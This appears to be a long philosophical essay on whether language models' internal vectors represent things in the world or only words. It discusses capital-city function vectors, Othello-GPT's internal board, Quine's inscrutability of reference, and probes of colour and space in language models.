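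The effect was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. However, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples in which another country-to-capital vector changed what GPT-J wrote in ordinary sentences, so that a visitor to Italy "was in Rome" and a visitor to Mongolia was in Ulaanbaatar. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The relation between a country and its official language is not one-to-one, because many countries can share a language.

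### What the vector could represent

The vector can't represent Warsaw, because adding it can also produce "Beijing". If it represents anything, it represents a relation, which could be between a country and its seat of government, or between a country's name and the name people write when they mention its capital. After the addition, the residual stream would then represent either the city or its name.

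The vector addition that produces a capital isn't evidence that the model represents the city rather than its name. The model also turns "silver" into "Silver" by this kind of addition, and that relation holds only between words.

Spelling is easier to exclude. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used two kinds of attention head in Meta's Llama-2-7b, one that copies the meaning of an earlier word and one that copies its exact tokens. For each kind, they combined the weights of 80 heads into a filter, applied it to the model's activations, and tested sums such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing". These sums were right 80% of the time with the meaning filter and 47% of the time without a filter. The token filter worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding".

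The capital relation therefore depends mostly on information other than spelling. That information could still be about how people use the names, because a model can learn from text that "Beijing" and "Athens" occur in similar sentences.

### If the capital moved to Kraków

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which the two readings give different results. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly. Most people still write "Warsaw", and the model still answers "Warsaw" because nobody has retrained it.

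| The model's task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" just after the move | "Kraków" just after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| naming the capital | correct | error | correct |
| predicting what people write | correct | correct | error |

Watching the model would not show which row applies, since it answers "Warsaw" in either case. Williams therefore follows Shea and holds that training determines the model's task, because training is the process that stabilised its behaviour.

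In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the text. If the author wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the algorithm adjusts the model towards "Sydney". The facts affect training only through what people write. Williams concludes that a model trained only in this way, such as GPT-2 Medium, has the task of predicting text, so its "Warsaw" is still correct after the move.

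A model's overall task doesn't settle what its parts represent. If a character in a story is bad at geography, a model might first work out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then predict "Sydney" because the character would probably get it wrong. In that case, an earlier state would represent the real capital, and the model would use that state to predict text. Alternatively, the model might go straight from "Australia" to "Sydney" using patterns in how the names occur together.

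Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Text sometimes commonly pairs a country with a city that isn't its capital, as it probably does with Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos. A researcher could alter the activations in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, then alter them to match the common pairings, and compare how much each change improves the model's predictions. If matching the real capitals helped more, that would be evidence that the model uses them. The closest existing experiment, on the locations of cities, altered only the match with real geography, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

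The proposed experiment could rule out the crude idea that the model only pairs names that often occur together. It would be less effective against a better words-only reading, on which the vector represents the name that writers usually give as the capital. That name is almost always the real capital. For example, most people complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". The usual name and the real capital differ only where most writers are wrong, as in the weeks after the move to Kraków.

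### The octopus

The best-known argument that the vector represents only words is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one.

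Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the islanders might never notice the change. The argument still holds, because it concerns what the replies are about, not how good they are.

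The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point earlier about computer programs that manipulate symbols. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the neural network version the vector grounding problem, because a language model's vectors seem to be connected only to other vectors.

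The octopus argument depends on the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts. The argument from next-token training is different, since it would apply even if the model's states did carry information about cities. On a functional theory of representation, a state represents what training selected it to indicate, and pretraining selects states only for predicting text. Anyone who claims that the model's states represent things in the world has to answer both arguments.

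### Testimony

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only a link between a representation and the thing it is about can solve the grounding problem. If a model linked the word "football" to images of people kicking a ball, it would connect one representation with another, which leaves open how either is connected to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that a link to the thing represented is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

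The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

They think text can satisfy the first condition, because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have described it. In the same way, Warsaw's status as the capital influenced what officials, journalists and encyclopedia editors wrote, and their writing influenced the model. If Kraków had been the capital for the past century, the text would have been different, and so would the model's states.

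One objection is that people who hear about uranium already understand words such as "metal" and "heavy" from experience, whereas a model trained on text does not. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on people's contact with the world. Another objection, from Williams, is that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come. This seems more serious for coconuts than for capitals, because the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, while what people write about the capital of Poland is a good guide to which city it is.

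The model's state carries information about both the city and the word, just as the frog's visual state carries information about both the fly and the pattern on its retina. The causal condition therefore doesn't settle whether the vector represents the city or the word, and only the second condition could favour the city.

### Feedback from people and from checks

Companies usually train a chatbot further after pretraining. In one common method, people rank several answers to a question by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the company adjusts the chatbot to give answers that this network scores highly. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that this can give the model a task that involves the world. If raters preferred "Warsaw" because it was the true answer, the model is disposed to say "Warsaw" partly because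 Warsaw was the capital.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it performs by doing so, such as stating facts correctly. Similarly, the magnets in Dretske's bacteria indicate oxygen-free sediment by indicating magnetic north.

As with the bacteria, more than one description of the model's task may fit. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, so if they hadn't heard about the move to Kraków, they would mark down the right answer and reward "Warsaw". The task could therefore be to state the truth or to give answers that raters approve of. A reader of the 2026 post objected along these lines that a human always judges whether the system has succeeded.

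A defender can reply that a function can be real even if a system often fails to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey animals, which frequently react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. The function of their detectors is still to detect predators. Likewise, raters may sometimes reward a falsehood, but feedback would not have made the model more accurate if they had not usually been right. This is a reason to describe the task in terms of truth rather than approval, at least on subjects that raters know well. The reason is weaker where raters share a mistake.

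Some feedback does not depend on opinion. If a model writes a program, a computer can run it and check the result, so the model is rewarded for writing programs that work, or at least pass the tests. Automatic checks help less with capitals, because a marking script normally compares answers with a written list. If the list is out of date, the script will reward "Warsaw" too.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function by including examples of a task done correctly. The question about Poland followed one such example, the correct capital of France. If so, the vector might have represented a relation between places when it produced "Warsaw" there, but not when the researchers moved it into the nonsense prompt about mugs and China. It would be odd for the vector's content to change while the vector and its effect stay the same, but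 a theory that ties content to the current task may have to accept this.

### Words that inherit their reference

Another argument for worldly content relies on the history of the words. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

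According to externalism, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Speakers can also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches when they say "beech", because the word means whatever tree the experts use it for. A model's word "Warsaw" might similarly refer to Warsaw because of where the word came from, regardless of the model's abilities.

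This would explain why both rows of the Kraków table seem reasonable. After the move, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is false, because its words refer to Poland and Warsaw. The model's choice of "Warsaw" could still be a successful prediction of what people write.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. Membership may require an intention, perhaps only an implicit one, to use words as the community does. They cite several less favourable results:

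- Gary Ostertag, in a manuscript on externalism and language models subtitled "Some negative results", denies that the models have the intentions that reference requires.
- Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for plain language models.
- DeVault, Oved and Stone argued in 2006 that it did not support reference for the language software of that time, though in principle it could.

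Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take an intermediate position. They deny that the models belong to our speech communities, but think the models' words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people to agree that he could refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and people may assume he has intentions, so the case is weaker evidence about a system whose intentions are in dispute.

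In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely and need adapting. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a loan applicant the number 550. The program's arithmetic doesn't make the number a credit score, since the same network could have learned to predict political affiliation from other training data. They suggest that the number is about credit risk because of how the program was developed.

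A model's internal states might not refer to anything, even if its words do. A photocopy of a page about Peano refers to Peano, but no part of the photocopier represents him. The history of the word "Warsaw" is therefore not enough to show that the capital-city vector represents a relation between places. We also need to know what the vector does in the model and why training produced it.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, reject the assumption that meaning requires reference. They hold that a model's words have meaning through the inferences that connect them, and that truth for such a model is a matter of consensus. On this view, if Poland moved its capital, "Warsaw" would presumably remain the true answer until enough people changed what they said. That is hard to accept, because an official decision moves a capital even if hardly anyone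 has heard about it.

### A vector from pretraining in a trained chatbot

Suppose a model learns a capital-city vector in pretraining, and a company then uses feedback to turn the model into a truthful chatbot. If function determines content, the chatbot's answers may now be right or wrong about geography. It is less clear whether the vector's content has changed too, and this may depend on how the feedback affected the vector.

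The case is clearest when feedback has changed the vector itself. If the vector used to lead from "Australia" to "Sydney" and now leads to "Canberra", training for truth has shaped it, so it is more plausible than before that the vector represents a relation between places.

Alternatively, feedback might have changed only the layers after the vector, so that they correct "Sydney" to "Canberra". On Millikan's theory, the vector's content could still change, because its consumer's function now depends on the vector leading towards the true answer. On a theory like Neander's, the vector would keep its old content, because it still responds to the same things.

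In the third case nothing changed, because the vector already gave the right capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their post that states which help a model answer truthfully persist through further training because they carry information that matters to its success. In natural selection, a trait can persist because animals with worse versions leave fewer young. A chatbot doesn't compete with worse versions of itself during training, so the claim must be that if the vector had led to false answers, feedback would have changed it.

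Researchers could test this by damaging the vector in a copy of the pretrained model, so that the model gave wrong capitals, and then applying the same feedback. If the feedback repaired the vector, this would be evidence that the feedback maintains the vector for the sake of true answers. If the model instead learned to find capitals without the vector, there would be less reason to think so.

A chatbot still writes fiction and imitates people who know little geography. The same vector may therefore help produce both true answers and likely text, and training may have rewarded both uses. The vector could represent different relations on different occasions, or there may be no fact about which one it represents, as Dennett held about the frog's detector.

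### Images, robots and web searches

Many models in 2026 also take images, run code and act on websites. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for worldly content. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link the word "Warsaw" with the look and sound of the city's streets. But it would still learn only from recordings and be rewarded only for predicting them.

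By the same reasoning, they doubt that CLIP's states represent anything beyond its images and captions, because its training rewards only matching one with the other. An image does have a more direct causal connection with a city than a sentence does, since light from the buildings produced it, but that connection doesn't give CLIP's states the function of representing the city.

A language model can also control a robot without its states gaining any new function. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples gave the model's states no new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, body positions and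 actions. At least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot produce the intended result in the world.

After the move to Kraków, a model that searched the web for the announcement could answer "Kraków" even if its capital-city vector still led from "Poland" to "Warsaw". It might not use the vector at all. Merullo and colleagues found that when a prompt contained the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", GPT-2 Medium reached "Warsaw" at layer 16 without first predicting "Poland". In a similar comparison using the colours of objects, they removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a much larger model. Accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt and by 73% when it could not.

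The model and its search tool together might therefore track the real capital while the vector does not. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the language model, a planning component, the whole system or a process of using tools over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. Adding a search tool after training does not give the capital-city vector a new history.

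Further training on tasks that use a tool could make the capital-city vector contribute to outcomes that depend on where a government sits. Suppose engineers reward a model for booking trains to the right capital, and the model uses the vector to choose the destination. But if the reward comes when a confirmation page shows the expected name, the training history is also consistent with the vector representing something more proximal, the name on the page.

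## The board inside a model trained on Othello moves

It is hard to test whether a vector represents the capital of Poland or only the name people usually write, because the two almost always coincide. Board games are easier to study because anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position after any list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

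Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs on it. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

### A transformer that receives only moves

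Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the rules, a picture of the board, or any statement that squares such as B4 and C4 are adjacent. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on C5 had an error rate of 0.02%.

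Li and colleagues trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which measure activations along a direction, were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer of the transformer. A two-layer network used as a probe was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe this powerful might itself be computing the board. The same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares in a control with an untrained transformer, which partly answers this worry.

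Interventions give better evidence. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The average was 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, so the model can't have learned the right moves for those boards case by case from its training games.

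*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features, so the finding is not limited to one network.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with black and white labels.

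Suppose a black disc stays on D3 for four turns, starting with black's, and the reading along a direction is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The readings are +1, −1, +1, −1. A white disc gives the opposite readings, so no cut-off separates black from white, but a cut-off of 0 separates "mine" from "yours". A more complex probe can recover the colour by combining the reading with whose turn it is.

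If the direction represented "black disc on D3", it would be wrong on every second turn. "Disc of the player about to move" is therefore the better candidate, and an experiment could decide between the two. That experiment leaves open closer alternatives, such as "disc of the player who made the move before last". The labels were based on strict alternation, under which that player is also the one about to move. Othello players must pass when they have no legal move, so games with a pass could distinguish these two descriptions.

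The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square's state by adding its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

They warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a neuron's activation equalled the square of the distance between two objects, one researcher might say that it represents distance and another that it represents squared distance. Each distance has exactly one square, so these candidates, unlike "black" and "mine", coincide in every possible case.

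### Four rivals

The activations might represent the board, only the legal next moves, or a summary of the moves so far, such as which squares the players used and in what order. These hypotheses predict different results when a researcher compares two cases.

| Candidate content | Two lists lead to the same board | Two boards allow the same next moves | One list, under two sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
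| the board | same content | different content | different content if the boards differ |
| the legal next moves | same content | same content | different content only if the legal moves differ |
| a summary of the moves | different content | different content | same content |

The fourth possibility is that the model has a collection of local rules, each covering a few squares, and nothing that should be called a board.

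### Boards that allow the same next moves

A model trained to predict legal moves has to compute them somewhere. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing and those that would be legal only for the other player. The activations therefore represent the legal moves as well as the board.

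The interventions are strong evidence against reading the D3 direction as a list of legal moves. A direction for "E2 is a legal move" should promote E2 in every game, but adding "mine" for D3 changes the predictions differently depending on what surrounds D3, and nearly always produces the right moves for that board. However, the researchers chose edits that changed which moves were legal, so the experiments don't show whether the model uses a square's state when it makes no difference to the next move.

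Late in the game, the model may rely less on its internal board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler methods work when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the internal board in this half of the game still changed the predictions correctly, reducing errors per position from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler methods.

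*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that legal predictions alone are weak evidence that a model represents the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may use any column that isn't full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability has no information about the board, but it suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

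Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different boards and a continuation is legal from only one board, the model should accept it only after the list that leads to that board. They also replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones and checked whether the whole game stayed legal. They tested the model trained on random games and another that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games.

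| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| same continuations after lists that lead to the same board | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| share of the distinguishing continuations it finds for different boards | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| games that stay legal when 10% of moves are replaced | 97% | 5% |

The championship model's first two scores may make it look worse than it is. A continuation counted as accepted only if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%, and a model of expert play can be expected to give bad legal moves less than that. This threshold is a less plausible explanation for the last row, because there the model made illegal moves. The second model may not represent what the first does, although both usually predict legal moves.

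The first model's success counts against a summary that preserves the order of moves, but it is weaker evidence against the legal-moves reading. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every step, so it could work out the legal moves from that list each time without ever representing the full board.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what such models carry over to new tasks. They gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained models further on 100 examples, and looked at how the models labelled other lists of moves. On a scale where 1 means that a model fully distinguishes two boards, the transformer scored 0.625 for boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves. It tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

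The test used only openings of up to ten moves, and it measures which distinctions a model learns from easily, which may differ from what its activations already represent. A score of 0.458 also means the transformer still partly distinguished boards with the same legal moves. In another of the group's tests, models learned to predict which colour had more discs, which the legal moves don't determine. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The model apparently carries over more than the legal moves, but it learns most easily from the distinctions that affect which moves are legal.

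### One list of moves and two boards

Under fixed rules, a list of moves determines the board, so it is hard to tell whether the model represents the board or a summary of the list. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules in *MetaOthello*. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If black traps white discs on B4, C4 and D4, ordinary Othello turns all three black, but the variant leaves C4 white. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

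Linear probes recovered the appropriate board from models trained on each game. A summary of the moves that ignored the rules would be the same for both games, so these models must represent more than that. Chawla and colleagues also trained a model on one game with two unrelated sets of tokens for the squares. The directions for the two boards matched almost perfectly after a single rotation of the activation space, which suggests that the model's representation of the board doesn't depend on particular tokens.

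When a model is trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant, a list of moves could come from either game until it includes a move that is legal in only one. Before that point, the model's activations carried information about both boards. An MLP in the fourth layer added distinguishing information almost entirely about the squares where the boards differed. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% went to moves from ordinary Othello. Steering the components that select between the games raised this share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other.

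Adding a direction for the variant at the fifth layer also made the model predict more of the variant's moves, but barely changed how well probes could read the variant's board. The predictions therefore depend on something besides the board that the probes read, in this case the rules the model applies to that board.

### Separate rules for separate squares

Some researchers describe Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics. One heuristic might be that if black has just played D3 when D4 is white and D5 is black, then D4 turns black. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that found a neuron that fires after such a move and updates the model's representation of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes many neurons using such rules, but still holds that the model first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

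A model can use local rules and still represent a board, because the rules can be how it computes the state of D4. The rules would be an alternative to a board if each one affected the predictions directly, without a shared representation of D4. The interventions are evidence against this, since changing one direction corrects the predictions for the moves that depend on D4.

A weaker version is that the model represents 64 separate squares, not the board as a whole. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the 192 directions, three for each square, can be built from two shared sets of vectors, one for the squares and one for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The square vectors were arranged roughly by row and column, although the probe had no information about which squares are neighbours. Changing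 several squares at once also left almost no errors.

This makes it unlikely that the model has 64 unrelated detectors. The arrangement by row and column is weaker evidence that the model represents a board, because neighbouring squares tend to have related states anyway. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even when they probed an untrained network.

### A game that nobody played on a board

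For the model trained on random games, the board is the best candidate for what the square directions jointly represent, but what "board" refers to here is less clear. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the result to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of your Othello game. The seeds in that comparison match a real game, whereas a computer generated the model's 20 million training games without anyone placing discs on a board.

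One distal candidate is the record of the position that the generating program presumably kept in memory. This record helped cause the later moves in each list, so it suits theories that require a causal connection. Another candidate is the abstract position that follows from the moves and the rules, which is not an event and can't cause anything. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the second view, treating the target as the game's own dynamics and relying on a convention to link each token to a square. Shea's theory could allow this too, if the match with the abstract position best explains how the model predicts legal moves.

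The convention comes from the researchers. A panel of 64 lamps, each red, green or off, could follow the same rules and produce the same lists of moves, and no probe or edit would show that the model represents discs rather than lamps. The experiments support only the claim that the model represents 64 places, each in one of three states, which change as the rules of Othello require.

The program's record and the abstract position could differ if a bug made the program flip the wrong disc in one game. If the model's activations then showed the disc that the rules require, they would represent the abstract position correctly but misrepresent the record. Training can't have favoured either content if the two never differed. The move lists that fit both of Chawla and colleagues' games are a similar case that really occurs. The program followed one set of rules for each list, so it had only one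 of the two boards in memory. Activations that carry both boards at best leave open which one it was, but they correctly represent the two positions that the moves allow.

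## Colour words, rotated worlds and Quine's inscrutability of reference

No experiment on the Othello model could show that it represents discs rather than coloured lamps, because a game played with either could have the same rules. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem for language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a brief stretch of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the linguist can't find a case where only one of the three applies. Quine called this problem the inscrutability of reference.

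Psychologists often cite Quine for the idea that a word has infinitely many possible meanings. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) models an ideal learner who lists the plausible meanings each time a word comes up and keeps only those that have been on every list. The paper shows that this learner can find the right meaning in finite time even if there are infinitely many, provided that each wrong one is sometimes missing from the list. "Undetached rabbit part" need never be missing, since it applies whenever "rabbit" does. The learner can reject it only by treating it as less plausible from the start.

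Demichelis compares the wolf classifier to Quine's linguist, but the classifier's case is easier because a wolf can stand on grass instead of snow, whereas a rabbit can't appear without its parts.

### Swapping every reference at once

Quine later gave a more general argument using what he called proxy functions. A proxy function pairs each object with a partner, and no two objects share a partner. We take each name to refer to the partner of the object it usually refers to, and reinterpret the other words to match.

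Suppose a language has names for three cities and one relation, "is north of". In the new interpretation, "Oslo" refers to Rome, "Rome" refers to Cairo and "Cairo" refers to Oslo, while "is north of" means "is older than".

| Sentence | What it means in the new interpretation | Truth value in both |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo is north of Rome" | Rome is older than Cairo | true |
| "Rome is north of Cairo" | Cairo is older than Oslo | true |
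| "Oslo is north of Cairo" | Rome is older than Oslo | true |
| "Cairo is north of Rome" | Oslo is older than Cairo | false |

The remaining sentences also keep their truth values, so we can't tell from a list of the true sentences which interpretation is right. A familiar relation happened to fit here, but if none had, we could have defined one by listing the pairs it holds between, so the method works for any number of objects.

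Hilary Putnam extended the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to what would be true if things were different. In his example, as things actually are, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. "A cat is on a mat" is still true, because some cherries are on trees. If cats were on mats but no cherries were on trees, the words would have their usual meanings. If no cat were on any mat, "cat" would refer to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and the sentence would be false because no cherry is on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible situations as it is with its usual meaning. Testing a network on new inputs would not rule out a reinterpretation like this, because the reinterpretation already covers the new cases.

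An obvious reply is that cats cause us to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to reinterpret, since the word "cause" could have a different meaning too. The philosopher David Lewis objected that the reply requires causation itself to connect words with things, whatever the word "cause" means. Lewis seems right, and causation does exclude the cherries. Causation helps less with the rabbit, because light from the rabbit reaches the linguist by coming from its parts.

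### A gate that computes "and" or "or"

A similar problem affects claims about what a circuit computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only if both input voltages are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false gives false | true, true gives true |
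| low, high | low | false, true gives false | true, false gives true |
| high, low | low | true, false gives false | false, true gives true |
| high, high | high | true, true gives true | false, false gives false |

The gate computes "and" if high voltage means true, and "or" if low voltage means true. A "not" gate doesn't have this problem, because it still turns true into false and false into true when the labels are swapped. Fresco and colleagues note that any circuit built only from gates that compute the same function under either labelling will also compute the same function under either labelling.

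Suppose a neuron fires only when an earlier feature for whiskers and another for pointed ears both fire. A researcher who takes high activations to mean that something is present would say that it computes "whiskers and ears". Someone who takes low activations to mean that something is absent would say that it computes "no whiskers or no ears". These descriptions agree about every picture, so the choice between them is harmless once we know what the inputs represent. The choice is a problem if we want to work out what the inputs represent from the function the neuron computes, because we have to interpret the inputs before we can say which function that is. Fresco and colleagues suggest looking for further evidence in neighbouring parts of the system.

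### Counting cats and counting cat parts

A feature labelled "cat" might represent cats or undetached cat parts. Any picture that contains one contains the other, just as any figure with three sides has three angles, so neither recordings nor interventions can show which one the feature represents.

Gareth Evans argued in 1975, and Jerry Fodor in 1994, that the way words combine narrows down what they could refer to. Consider a brown rabbit with one white foot. The foot is a white undetached rabbit part, so if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", people should accept "white gavagai". If they refuse, that favours "rabbit". Questions about number and identity may also help. Someone who sees one rabbit and says there is one gavagai is probably not talking about parts, and neither is someone who says that the ear and the tail belong to the same gavagai.

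Quine anticipated some of this. The linguist could translate the word for "same" as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and adjust the number words similarly. But each adjustment has to work wherever the word occurs. To explain why people reject "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white foot, we might say that "white" means "part of a white animal". But then "white foot" would be false of that rabbit's foot, which people would call a white foot. So the reply is fairly strong against "undetached rabbit part". It is weaker against a proxy function, which adjusts every word at once and so never produces a mismatch.

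A feature with one activation for the whole picture gives no evidence of this kind, because it doesn't count anything. A circuit that counts would be more informative. Suppose a network has a cat feature for each region of a picture, and a later circuit uses these features to output the number two. Two is the right answer for cats but not for cat parts. Someone could still hold that the features represent parts, and that the circuit counts the animals the parts belong to. This would be harder to maintain if the same circuit also output four when given ear features, because the four ears belong to only two animals. The circuit would have to count animals when given cat features but ears when given ear features. A circuit that many kinds of object share is therefore better evidence than one that only counts cats.

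### The structure of colour

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Quine's argument that shared words are not enough for people and AI systems to understand each other, and argues that they also need a shared conceptual structure. This suggests that a state's relations to other states could also settle what it represents. For instance, orange lies between red and yellow, so a state that represents orange should lie between those for red and yellow.

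In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this structure in language models trained only on text. They took the 18 most common colour names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They gave each name a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They also took a vector for each name from BERT and two similar models.

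In one test, the researchers ranked pairs of colours by their similarity in CIELAB and by the similarity of the vectors for their names, then compared the two rankings. When the names appeared in randomly chosen sentences, the correlation at BERT's best layer was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The rankings therefore agreed about 63% of the time on which of two pairs was more alike, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant. Most of the agreement came from broad groups, such as violet being close to purple and far from olive, rather than from the order within each group.

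In the other test, they trained a linear map to predict a colour's position from the vectors for its names. For BERT, the map explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map trained on shuffled colours. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour name gave about 71 points, so much of this structure is easy to find in text.

Both tests start with the correct pairing of names and colours and show that it fits better than a random one, but another systematic pairing might fit almost as well. If the colour space were perfectly symmetrical, we could reflect it so that "red" was paired with green and "green" with red, and every distance would stay the same. The real space is lopsided, which helps to rule out such swaps. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue.

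### Maps and rotated worlds

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps of places in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places across the world, in the United States and in New York City through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to 117 landmarks in the human body.

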